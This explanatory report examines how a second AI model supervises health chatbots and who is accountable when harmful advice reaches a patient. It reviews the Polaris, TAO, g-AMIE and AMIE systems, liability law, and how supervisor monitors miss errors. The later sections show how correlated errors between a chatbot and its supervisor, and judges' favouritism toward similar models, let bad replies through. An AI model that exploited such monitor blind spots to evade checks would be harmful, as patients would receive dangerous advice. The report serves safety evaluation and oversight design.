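# Who is accountable for errors when one AI model supervises another in health chatbots

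## What it means for one model to supervise another

A supervised health chatbot answers patients' questions while a second AI model checks the exchange. Depending on the design, the second model can block a reply, change it, or bring in a clinician. A model does most of the checking because of the volume of conversations. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, counted 352,649 conversations with its coaching chatbot over about ten months. Few clinics could read every reply at that rate, and Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, argue that trying to would be unsafe, because people watching for rare errors struggle to stay attentive for more than half an hour. (Three of the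 five researchers work for Grow Therapy.) When harmful advice still gets through, the chatbot, the supervising model and a number of people have each had some chance to stop it.

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man messages his clinic's chatbot at ten in the evening. He has had pressure in his chest on and off since dinner and wonders whether the food was too rich. The chatbot drafts a reply saying that this sounds like heartburn, that an antacid may help, and that he should book an appointment if it continues. Chest pressure can also mean a heart attack. A second model, the supervisor, checks the draft before the patient sees it. If the supervisor blocks the draft, the patient sees an instruction to call an ambulance and a nurse gets an alert. Otherwise, he receives the chatbot's reply, takes an antacid and goes to bed.

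Chatbots do make this kind of mistake. Hua and colleagues gave eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, patient messages reconstructed from medical dialogues and consultations, with a short instruction to be brief and safe. On average, the models recommended urgent care in 75.8% of the cases that needed it, and their most common error was to recommend a non-urgent visit instead. GPT-5.5 missed the fewest urgent cases, 9.8%, but it also sent 16.5% of the non-urgent ones to urgent care. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model built for medicine, missed 56.9% of the urgent cases. The test included only 51 urgent cases, so the figure for any single model is rough.

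### The parts of a supervised system

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, so the same kind of program can write a reply to a patient or evaluate a reply that another program wrote.

The chatbot is the model that talks to the patient. The supervisor model checks the chatbot's conversation or its draft replies, and both can run on the same underlying model. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of g-AMIE, a Google research system, with actors playing patients. In g-AMIE, the agent that interviews the patient and the agent that checks its drafts both run on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A human reviewer, usually a clinician, takes over conversations that the system escalates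 (hands to a person) or reads a sample of conversations later. The deployer is the clinic, health system or company that offers the chatbot to patients. Developers make the models and the products built on them, and several are often involved. In the chest-pressure case, one company might have trained the language model, another might have turned it into a symptom checker, and a third might have sold the clinic its supervisor model.

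The chatbot and the supervisor model are software that carries out choices people made earlier. Someone at a developer wrote the instructions the supervisor model used to assess the antacid reply. Someone at the clinic decided who, if anyone, would check alerts at ten at night.

### Gates, auditors and fixed rules

The errors a supervisor model can prevent depend first on whether it can hold back a reply. A gate is a check that a reply must pass before the patient sees it, while an auditor runs alongside or after the conversation and cannot block replies. Suppose a chatbot advises a man with chest pressure to take an antacid. A gate may stop the advice before he sees it. If the clinic has only an auditor, it may learn of the mistake the next morning, after he has taken the antacid and gone to bed. That helps the next patient, and perhaps him too if someone calls him. However, a gate makes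 patients wait while the check runs, and it has to assess a conversation that is still unfinished.

Grow Therapy uses AI models to supervise its coaching model both during and after conversations. One model assesses each client message while the coaching model is writing. If it finds a serious concern, the system stops the conversation and notifies the client's therapist. Another model scores every conversation afterwards, and clinicians read a selection.

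What a gate checks also matters. Grow Therapy's looks for signs of danger in what the client writes, while g-AMIE's checks what the chatbot is about to send. A gate that checks the patient's messages could react to the chest pressure regardless of what the chatbot had drafted. It would have much less evidence of danger if the patient's question sounded harmless and the chatbot's answer was the dangerous part.

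A supervisor model also differs from a fixed rule, such as a keyword trigger that displays an emergency number whenever a message contains "chest pain". The man in the example wrote "pressure", so the rule would not fire. A model can take in the rest of the sentence, along with slang and misspellings. But a rule gives the same result every time, and anyone can look up why it fired, while a model's result can vary between runs. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. They ran a language model four times over each of 10,000 conversations to look for suicide or self-harm risk, using the same text and instructions each time. It flagged 576 conversations at least once, but flagged 318 of those in only one or two of the four runs.

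Models also miss things that no list of keywords would catch. One user of the chatbot Ash had explained a private code of shapes and colours to it for thoughts of self-harm. When the user later wrote only in that code, the separate safety classifier supervising the chatbot did not react, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

### Four outcomes

A supervisor model can catch an error, as when it stops the antacid reply, or miss one, as when it lets the same reply pass. It can also raise a false alarm by intervening when nothing is wrong. Clinicians at Grow Therapy noticed that the safety model was needlessly sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. The company then adjusted the threshold, the level of estimated risk above which the system escalates. Scult and colleagues report fewer needless interruptions afterwards and no loss in detecting real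 danger, though they give no figures for either.

In the remaining outcome, the supervisor model introduces an error into a correct chatbot reply. In g-AMIE, the checking agent removes individual medical advice from the drafts, including referrals and other tailored interventions. That is sensible when a physician supplies the advice later. But if the same check were used on a chatbot that works without a physician, it could delete the sentence that tells the patient to call an ambulance.

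Vedadi and colleagues measured something close to this with human supervisors. Experienced physicians reviewed and edited g-AMIE's case notes in 60 scenarios. Other physicians judged that the edits made the diagnoses worse in 21.7% of the scenarios and better in only 6.7%. The supervisors were working in an unfamiliar set-up and probably not at their best, but the result still suggests that an extra check can do harm.

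Sorting cases into these four groups requires an agreed right answer, which can be hard to get for urgency. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), from Macquarie University and the Australian health service NSW Health, re-examined the four cases behind that figure. The failure rate was 17% with the original test format and 50% when the models could answer in free text. All the free-text answers counted as failures advised getting care the same day, which the scoring treated as not urgent enough. A deployer therefore has to decide before launch whether "see a doctor today" counts as an error for a man with chest pressure, or its error rates will mean little.

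### Three measures of a supervisor model

Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's verdicts. This time a conversation counted as flagged if the model had flagged it in at least three of the four runs.

| | Model flagged it | Model did not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found suicide or self-harm content | 6 | 0 | 6 |
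| Clinicians found none | 5 | 589 | 594 |
| Total | 11 | 589 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that the model flags, 6 of 6, or 100%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone, 589 of 594, or 99.2%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are justified, 6 of 11, or 54.5%. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because there were only six dangerous cases, and its 95% confidence interval extends down to 54%.

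A model with 99.2% specificity can be wrong in almost half of its alerts if dangerous conversations are rare enough, because even a tiny error rate among the many harmless ones can produce about as many alerts as the dangerous ones do. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter from Verily, the health technology company where most of them work, on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. Sensitivity was 99.0% and specificity 99.2%, and 891 of the 898 alerts were right. If only 2% of messages were crises, 10,000 messages would include 200 crises, and the filter would flag 198 of them. It would also flag 0.8% of the other 9,800, which is about 78 false alarms. The positive predictive value would be 198 divided by 276, or about 72%, even though sensitivity and specificity had not changed.

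A supervisor model can also have a high positive predictive value and still miss most crises. On the same messages, OpenAI's general-purpose moderation model missed 523 of the 900 crises but raised only one false alarm, so its projected positive predictive value at 2% prevalence was 89.5%, higher than Verily's.

These numbers measure how well a model finds dangerous conversations, which is different from finding the chatbot's errors. In all six dangerous conversations in the table, Ash had already given the user crisis resources, so the supervising model had no chatbot mistake to catch. A clinic therefore can't use the 100% to estimate how often the model would stop a bad reply about an antacid.

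### Three senses of "accountable"

Suppose the antacid reply goes out and the patient comes to harm. Being accountable can mean having had the duty to prevent the error, having to explain it, or having to pay for it, and these can fall on different parties. The supervisor model's developer was best placed to test it on heart symptoms, and the clinic was best placed to have staff answer the alerts. Explaining the error may depend on records on a developer's servers that the clinic can't access, yet the clinic may still have to pay. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference that in most US states the health care provider is the liable party when an AI tool errs.

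Physicians are fighting that allocation. The American Medical Association wants accountability to rest with whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the association called for laws that protect physicians who use AI products as intended and require AI companies to carry liability insurance. The association also wants hospitals and other organisations that require the use of a particular AI product to be accountable for the errors that product causes.

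A design document that names an accountable person may still leave much about accountability unresolved. In g-AMIE, the overseeing physician "retains accountability" for the clinical decision. Yet in 10% of the consultations, the checking agent missed some individual medical advice, which reached the patient actor before any physician had opened the case, so the physician could hardly have prevented it.

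However accountability for an error is divided, neither model can bear a share of it. When a physician supervises a nurse practitioner, both hold licences and both can be sued. A supervising model has no licence and cannot be sued, because the law gives duties and debts only to legal persons, meaning human beings and organisations such as companies, and no US state has made an AI system one. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as a person's legal rights and obligations under state law, and its section *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) expressly forbids government bodies to grant it to artificial intelligence or recognise it there. Idaho and North Dakota passed similar laws earlier, and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists Tennessee as well. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such laws as premature and too categorical, but its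 objection is to closing the question permanently and does not make a model a legal person today.

A supervisor model cannot owe the patient a duty of care, and it has no money or insurance to compensate the patient. It can generate a paragraph explaining why it approved the antacid reply, but it cannot testify, and a person would have to vouch for the paragraph's accuracy.

Air Canada tried to avoid liability by arguing before a British Columbia tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and lost. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) analysis cites the case in support of the bill, which has since become law as California Civil Code section 1714.46. Under that section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence that others were at fault. The clinic can therefore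 argue that the developer sold it a supervisor model that could not detect heart symptoms, and the developer can reply that the clinic set the threshold too high or left the alerts unattended.

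## Mapping the layers of a supervised health chatbot

Neither side can argue that well without knowing what each layer of the system was able to do that night. Perhaps the supervisor model never received the patient's own message, or its alerts went to an inbox that nobody opened until morning. A clinic can find this out before launch by putting six questions to every layer, including the human ones:

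1. What does the layer receive: the patient's message, the chatbot's draft, the whole conversation, the medical record?
2. When does it act?
3. Can it stop a reply from reaching the patient?
4. Who built it?
5. Which base model (the general language model underneath the product) does it run on?
6. Whom does it alert when it fires, and when will that person see the alert?

In the chest-pressure case, a supervisor model that receives only the draft has sensible heartburn advice to check but not the sign of danger, which is in the patient's message. It also matters who built each model and which base model it uses, because a chatbot and a supervisor model with the same origins may be wrong on the same cases, a tendency called failure correlation. The clinic can also use these details to work out which company to ask when something goes wrong.

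Developers' names for their layers don't reliably show whether a layer can hold back a reply. Amazon, for example, divides its consumer health assistant, Health AI, into core agents, sub-agents, auditors and sentinels, and it evaluates every interaction automatically. A buyer would have to ask whether Amazon's "auditors" can hold back a reply, which auditors as defined in this report cannot, and whether the evaluation finishes before the patient reads the answer.

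### Polaris: supervision through the prompt

Hippocratic AI, a Californian company, makes voice agents that talk to patients by phone. *Polaris* (Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of the system behind them. That version handled low-risk calls that involve no diagnosis, such as checking on someone with heart failure after a hospital stay or going over the preparation for a colonoscopy. One language model, the primary agent, holds the conversation. Specialist support agents each have a narrow job: medications, lab results and vital signs, diet, hospital policies, the caller's identity, the list of topics to cover, and symptoms that a human should hear about.

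At each turn, speech recognition converts the patient's words into text. The support agents receive the conversation so far and return their findings in a fixed format. Ordinary program code turns these findings into short tasks and adds them to the primary agent's prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. In one simulated call, a patient reported a blood pressure of 140 over 90 and blamed miso soup. The labs agent added a note that both numbers were high, and the human intervention agent added an instruction to tell the patient that the care team would hear about it. The primary agent then wrote a reply that mentioned the salt in the soup and promised to pass the reading on.

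Most of this supervision therefore happens before there is a reply to check. Mukherjee and colleagues also say the support agents double-check what the primary agent tells patients, such as drug doses. But their algorithm for a single turn sends the reply as soon as the primary agent has written it, without comparing it with the tasks in the prompt. If the primary agent overlooks a task, the patient hears the mistake. Such support agents are neither gates nor auditors, since they can influence a reply but can't block it or check it afterwards.

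Some support agents may also report too late to shape the primary agent's answer. The primary agent waits for a support agent when the answer depends on it, such as when it needs a hospital's visiting hours. Other support agents work in the background, and their findings reach the primary agent at a later turn. A late warning can prompt a correction, but only after the patient has heard the original advice.

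The privacy agent can block the primary agent from seeing the patient's records until the person on the phone has confirmed their name and either a date of birth or a record number, so the primary agent can't leak the records before then. The checklist agent has much less power. When it and the primary agent disagreed about whether they had covered a topic such as diet, the call could get stuck, so the developers let the primary agent decide when to move on and had the checklist agent only record the result. That is probably harmless for diet advice, but a deployer should ask which other disagreements the primary agent is allowed to settle.

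Escalation depends on three more models. The first checks every turn for worrying symptoms and has to distinguish a patient whose neck hurts from one whose job is "a pain in the neck". If it finds a symptom, the system adds follow-up questions to the primary agent's prompt. The second model tracks whether the patient has answered them, and the third decides whether to transfer the call to a human nurse. If the man with chest pressure had phoned such a system, the first model would have had to recognise "pressure" as a symptom, because otherwise none of the later steps would have started. The primary agent would then have had to ask the follow-up questions, and the third model would have had to judge the answers correctly.

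Hippocratic AI trained the primary and support agents together. Nurses first held practice calls with actors and marked where a support agent should step in and what it should do. The company trained both kinds of agent on these calls, then put the system in the nurse's place, had nurses correct its replies, and repeated the process. When nurses rewrote a poor reply, the new version still had to follow the support agents' tasks. This training makes the primary agent more likely to obey warnings, including mistaken ones. Mukherjee and colleagues list false detections and conflicting tasks among the difficulties of the design. The shared training calls could also cause failure correlation, since a symptom that the nurses and actors never mentioned would be missing from the calls used to train every agent.

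More than 1,100 US nurses and more than 130 physicians evaluated Polaris by playing patients in calls with it and rating the calls. Sixty of the nurses also took calls from human nurses. The nurses found nothing incorrect in the medical advice in 96.9% of the Polaris calls and 81.2% of the human ones. They judged that the advice could cause minor harm in 1.3% of the Polaris calls and 4.1% of the human ones. Nurses flagged severe harm in 0.04% of the Polaris calls they rated and physicians in 0.15% of theirs, which probably means a call or two. They flagged it in none of the human calls, but those had too few raters to show much about rare errors.

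The raters knew when they were talking to an AI, and health professionals playing patients may describe symptoms more clearly than patients do. The results are also for the whole system, so they can't show how many of the primary agent's errors the support agents prevented. In separate tests on narrower tasks, such as detecting that a patient is taking the wrong dose, the specialist agents did much better than GPT-4, a much larger general model of the time. This is evidence of their specialist knowledge, but measuring how well they supervise would require running the same calls with and without them.

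#### What the company has said since 2024

The system has since grown far larger. Mukherjee's *Polaris 2.0* reported more than twenty support models, most of them running at the same time as the primary model, though the system does not use all of them for every utterance. NVIDIA later quoted Munjal Shah, Hippocratic AI's chief executive, on a version with 22 models, in which one speaks to the patient and the rest check for unsafe statements. Pennic's *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (2026) reports that the version released in November 2026 has 30 supervisor models and 142 monitors that run continuously in live use.

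The number of supervisor models is a poor guide to safety. Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 5.0* lists supervisor models for escalation, drug names and suicidal callers' safety under the same heading as ones for pronunciation, background television noise and support for sales representatives. A buyer needs to know which of them can change or stop a dangerous answer. The same page reports that the system scored 99.75% on the company's own benchmark for catching urgent symptoms and routing the patient to a clinician, up from 95.56% for the previous version. A hospital would also need the rate of unnecessary transfers to work out how many nurses to have on duty.

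The speed of a system like this limits what any gate could do. As Pennic describes it, Polaris 6 Ultra begins its first sentence within 278 milliseconds and plans each following sentence while the patient is listening to the one before. A check that needs the whole reply can't run before the patient hears its beginning, because the rest doesn't exist yet. The system logs each planning decision beside the transcript, which is useful to an auditor because medical directors can later look up which risks it flagged or put off.

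Every layer also depends on speech recognition, which is easy to overlook. If it transcribes one drug name as another, the primary agent and all thirty supervisor models may work from the wrong drug. In 2,778 real calls that clinicians reviewed, the newest speech recognition reduced misheard medications and symptoms from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls.

Hippocratic AI's call volumes are hard to compare over time because the company has used different terms for them, which may not mean the same thing. It counted 1.85 million completed patient calls when it released Polaris 3.0 in March 2025. Its page for Polaris 5.0 lists more than 180 million patient "interactions", and by November 2026 the figure was 323 million "conversations". Volume shows how widely hospitals use the system, and a rare error could have happened many times in 323 million conversations.

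### Tiered Agentic Oversight: passing hard cases upwards

Polaris divides supervision by subject, while *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) divides it by difficulty. Its system, TAO, is modelled on hospitals where a nurse passes a hard case to a physician, who passes it to a specialist. TAO is a research prototype that assesses written cases and benchmark questions, and it does not serve live patients.

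A model called the recruiter first reads the case and chooses the kinds of expertise the case needs, such as a pharmacist, an internist and an ethicist. A router places each of these agents in one of three tiers and sends the case to the entry point. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, its confidence in that level from 0 to 1, its reasoning, and a yes or no on escalation. A case is flagged for escalation if any agent in the tier recommends it or if the tier as a whole agrees on it. The agents in the tier above can send the case back with comments. They accepted 85.0% of the cases from tier 1 and 70.1% of those from tier 2. Another agent then reads all the opinions and writes the final assessment.

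The recruiter chooses all the experts at the start. If it classified the message about chest pressure and rich food as a question about digestion, it might not include a cardiologist, and none could join later, even if the other agents flagged concerns. The experts are also less independent than their titles suggest, because in the main benchmark tests the pharmacist, the physician and the specialist were all the same model with different instructions.

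#### Benchmarks and the missing tier

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, TAO scored higher than ten other set-ups on all five safety benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used. (With two other models, it led on only some benchmarks.) On prompts that clinicians and others had written to provoke bad medical answers, another language model judged 64.6% of TAO's responses appropriate, compared with 60.6% for the next best method, in which several models debate. More than a third of TAO's responses were still judged inappropriate. These base models are now old, so the differences between the designs are more informative than the scores.

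Accuracy on a set of triage decisions rose from about 57% with one agent to 68.6% with six, then fell slightly as more were added. TAO was also slower than a single model answering directly, averaging 19.4 seconds per case compared with 3.6 in a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Someone messaging a clinic might accept a twenty-second wait, but it would be a very long pause in a phone call.

The researchers also removed the tiers one at a time, and safety scores fell most without tier 1, the lowest. This makes sense because the higher tiers, however capable, never assess cases that tier 1 fails to pass on. In a related test, giving the strongest models to tier 1 worked almost as well as using the strongest model in every tier, and better than reserving them for the top. A deployer that can afford only one excellent supervisor model should probably put it in tier 1, which sees every conversation.

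The removal experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Tier 1 had three agents and tier 3 had one, so removing tier 1 also removed more of the system. Kim and colleagues also define the experiment's benchmark score as a measure of harmfulness, where lower is safer, but treat higher scores as better throughout their results. The most likely explanation is a mistake in the description, but this one result isn't enough for a buyer to base a design on.

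#### Confident requests for help

TAO can also flag cases for a human. Its agents' median confidence was higher, not lower, in the cases it flagged than in the others. TAO had rated most of the cases with confidence above 0.9 as high or critical risk.

The number measures confidence in the risk rating, so a high value can be a reason to call a doctor. An agent that is 95% sure a patient may be having a heart attack has good reason to call one, but an agent that is equally sure a patient has a cold does not. A system that called for help only when confidence was low would miss the first patient. A clinic therefore needs to know what a vendor's "confidence" refers to before using it to trigger alerts.

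In a test of the human part, six doctors each made their own decisions in 20 triage scenarios and then reviewed TAO's. TAO was right in 8 of the 20 without their feedback and in 12 with it, and the feedback made no right answers wrong. The doctors on their own averaged 51.8%. The decisions were about whom to treat with limited resources, and an answer counted as right if it matched the ethical priority set for the scenario, so these scores don't measure how well the doctors or TAO recognise an emergency.

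The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case had needed a human (a reliability of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect), but they did not agree at all on whether the system had dealt with the safety risks. This is a problem for any plan that lets one clinician decide whether the supervisor model did its job.

### g-AMIE: a gate for advice and a physician afterwards

The checking agent in Google's g-AMIE, called the guardrail agent, is a full gate. When a draft contains individual medical advice, such as a diagnosis, the agent rewrites the draft, with at most three attempts per turn because the patient is waiting. Anyone adapting the design has to decide what the patient should see if the third attempt still contains advice.

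The guardrail agent works from a long definition of medical advice with many examples, which the developers refined on conversations that medical students had labelled. The definition is hard to apply, and the agent can't be much more consistent than the people who define what it should stop. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80% of them. One borderline reply in the study suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings.

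The guardrail agent also stops only what its definition covers. It would probably remove the suggestion to take an antacid, since that is a treatment recommendation, but it has no instruction to check whether the interviewing agent asked if the pain spreads to the arm. In the study, the raters had a list of ten warning signs for each scenario. g-AMIE asked about 64.2% of them on average, more than the clinicians in either comparison group. Good clinicians don't ask about every possible sign, but when a missing question is an error, the guardrail agent can't catch it.

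#### The physician's screen

After the interview, another agent writes a case note with the patient's account, any measurements, a list of possible diagnoses and a plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A physician then opens the case in the "clinician cockpit", an interface Vedadi and colleagues designed with ten practising doctors. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

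The physician must approve the diagnosis and the plan before the patient receives them, but reviews the interview only after the patient has read it. Physicians in the study complained that the screen gave them too few ways to contact the patient or escalate a case.

#### The study and its results

The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups working under the same restriction on advice. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Patient actors played each of the 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE and once with each group. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had conducted the interview. Other physicians then rated the results.

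The nurse practitioners and physician assistants avoided giving individual advice in 91.7% of their consultations, about as often as g-AMIE, while the early-career physicians avoided it in 71.7%. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the physicians. The comparison somewhat favours the AI because physicians are used to giving advice as they go, none of the clinicians had any training for this unusual arrangement, and language models are good at following written instructions.

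Physician review caught some of the system's errors but left many uncorrected. The reviewing physicians approved g-AMIE's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. Across all the groups, they thought about 40% of the sections they reviewed needed an edit that mattered clinically, most often in the plan, where they added tests or moved the patient to a higher level of care. They were good at removing details that g-AMIE had made up. But their edits worsened g-AMIE's diagnoses more often than they improved them, and did not significantly improve the plans. Independent raters judged the physician's final decision favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases.

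Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than conducting a full consultation by text. The consultation times come from an earlier study, so the saving is an estimate across two experiments. Within the g-AMIE study, its cases took slightly longer to review than the human clinicians' cases, probably because its notes were longer. A hospital that hopes to save time should measure the saving with its own notes and physicians.

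Other deployers have put humans much closer to the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the French health company Alan, which excludes high-risk conversations and assigns each of the others to a general practitioner. The doctor has to rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. A patient could still act on a bad answer before the doctor reads it.

### AMIE in a clinic, with a doctor watching every chat

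*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) has since tested AMIE, the system from which g-AMIE derives, with real patients. AMIE interviewed 100 people in the days before their urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. This version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and, unlike g-AMIE, told patients about possible diagnoses, with a reminder to discuss them with their provider.

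The supervision was entirely human. A physician from the hospital watched each conversation live over a shared screen, out of the patient's sight. The study calls this person the "AI supervisor", another name that could mislead a buyer. Seven physicians took turns in this role, with instructions to interrupt if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or someone else, if the chat caused serious distress, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. As soon as the chat ended, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. A different clinician always saw the patient at the appointment, and received the transcript and a summary beforehand.

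None of the 100 conversations met the criteria for an interruption. That is encouraging, but the sample is small: if 3 in 100 such conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 without a stop would still happen about 5% of the time. Clinic staff had also already decided that the patients did not need emergency care, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. The man with chest pressure would very likely never have reached AMIE. AMIE may also have made smaller mistakes that did not lead to an interruption, since the physician could leave those for the talk afterwards.

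In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis recorded in the patient's records eight weeks later. Raters who did not know which plans came from AMIE found them about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective. Patients and clinicians never saw AMIE's plans, which the researchers recorded only for the comparison.

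Having one physician supervise each conversation protects patients well but saves no staff time. It is a way to gather evidence before removing supervision. The result can't show how the same chatbot would perform if a supervisor model replaced the physician, because that model is a different layer with different errors.

### The systems side by side

The table puts the six questions to the main supervising layers of each system and adds the kind of evidence behind it.

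| Layer | What it receives | When it acts | Can it stop a reply? | Builder and base model | Who hears about a problem | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris support agents (2024 version) | Conversation text; patient records for some agents | Before the reply, or in the background for a later turn | No, they add instructions to the prompt | Hippocratic AI, its own models | The primary agent | Clinicians playing patients |
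| Polaris escalation models (2024 version) | Conversation text | Symptom check at every turn | They can move the call to a person | Hippocratic AI, its own models | A human nurse, during the call | Clinicians playing patients |
| TAO's three tiers | A written case | Before a final assessment | No chatbot to stop; the output is an assessment | University and Google researchers; Gemini or OpenAI models | A doctor, when the agents ask for one | Benchmarks; 20 scenarios with six doctors |
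| g-AMIE guardrail agent | The draft reply | Before the patient sees it | Yes, it rewrites advice, up to three times | Google; Gemini 2.0 Flash, as for the interviewing agent | The physician can read the transcript later | Patient actors, 60 scenarios |
| g-AMIE reviewing physician | Transcript, note and draft message | After the interview | Only the final message | Human | The patient, by message or follow-up | Patient actors, 60 scenarios |
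| AMIE's watching physician | The live chat | During the chat and straight after it | Can end the chat | Human | The patient, in person on the video call | 100 real patients |

The table describes Polaris's 2024 design because Mukherjee and colleagues set it out step by step. Hippocratic AI now says in *Built For Trust* that its support models check the primary model's work "in real time", which could mean before the patient hears a sentence or while the patient is hearing it. A hospital negotiating a contract should find out which is true of each supervisor model that deals with urgent symptoms or medication, and get the name of the person who receives its alerts at night.

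## Testing whether the supervisor misses the same errors

Once a clinic knows which supervisor models can stop a reply, it needs to know how many of the chatbot's errors they would stop. A vendor's accuracy figure can be misleading, because a supervisor model can judge most conversations correctly and still let most of the bad replies through.

### How a supervisor model with 90% accuracy can miss 73% of errors

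In an illustrative example, a chatbot gives a wrong reply in 2% of conversations, and its supervisor model is wrong in 10%, counting both missed errors and false alarms. If the two models' errors were independent, the supervisor would be wrong 10% of the time whether or not the chatbot had made a mistake. Both would then fail in 0.2% of conversations (10% of 2%).

The errors of two language models are rarely independent. Statisticians measure the correlation with a coefficient written φ (phi), which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same cases. If p is the chatbot's error rate and q is the supervisor model's, the share of conversations in which both fail is

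pq + φ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p = 0.02, q = 0.10 and φ = 0.3, the calculation runs as follows:

- pq = 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, the share that chance alone would produce.
- p(1 − p) = 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and q(1 − q) = 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09.
- The square root of 0.0196 × 0.09 is 0.042.
- 0.3 × 0.042 = 0.0126, the extra share that comes from the correlation.
- 0.002 + 0.0126 = 0.0146, so both models fail in 1.46% of conversations.
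- 0.0146 ÷ 0.02 = 0.73.

The final figure is the conditional miss rate, the share of the chatbot's actual errors that the supervisor model fails to catch. It is 73%, compared with 10% for independent errors. Over 10,000 conversations the two cases look like this:

| | Independent errors | φ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot errors caught | 180 | 54 |
| Chatbot errors missed | 20 | 146 |
| Good replies wrongly flagged | 980 | 854 |
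| Supervisor model's accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns. A program that automatically approved every reply would have an accuracy of 98%. The supervisor model in the right-hand column raises fewer false alarms, so it might look like the better product in a demonstration.

At these error rates, the conditional miss rate is 10% plus 210% times φ. A φ of only 0.1 raises it to 31%, and at the highest possible φ, about 0.43, the supervisor model misses every error.

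φ can be high even when the models don't have the same blind spots. The program that approves everything is wrong exactly when the chatbot is, so its φ is 1, although it has nothing else in common with the chatbot. A good test has to distinguish between a supervisor model that misses errors because its threshold is too high, which the clinic can lower, and one that can't recognise the errors at any threshold the clinic could accept.

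### Two studies of how alike models' mistakes are

In 2025 two research groups showed that language models' mistakes overlap far more than chance would produce. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) devised chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a measure of how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions. CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option to calculate how often the two would give the same answer. It then subtracts the agreement expected by chance from two unrelated models with the same accuracy, and divides the result by the largest possible excess over chance.

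Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and put all their probability on one option. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.800 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A value of 0 would mean they agreed only as often as chance predicts.

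Goel and colleagues had nine models, called judges, mark 39 models' free-text answers to exam-style questions without access to the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers as correct from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, however, the Llama model had scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

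The researchers also sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. These models are all old now, but if the trend has continued, a clinic that buys the two best models available may get two that make similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the developers of TAO) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they chose randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

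Having the same developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. Having the same base architecture, which the researchers knew only for the larger leaderboard, raised it by 7.6 points. Pairs of accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they had different developers and architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that a chatbot and a supervisor model are unrelated.

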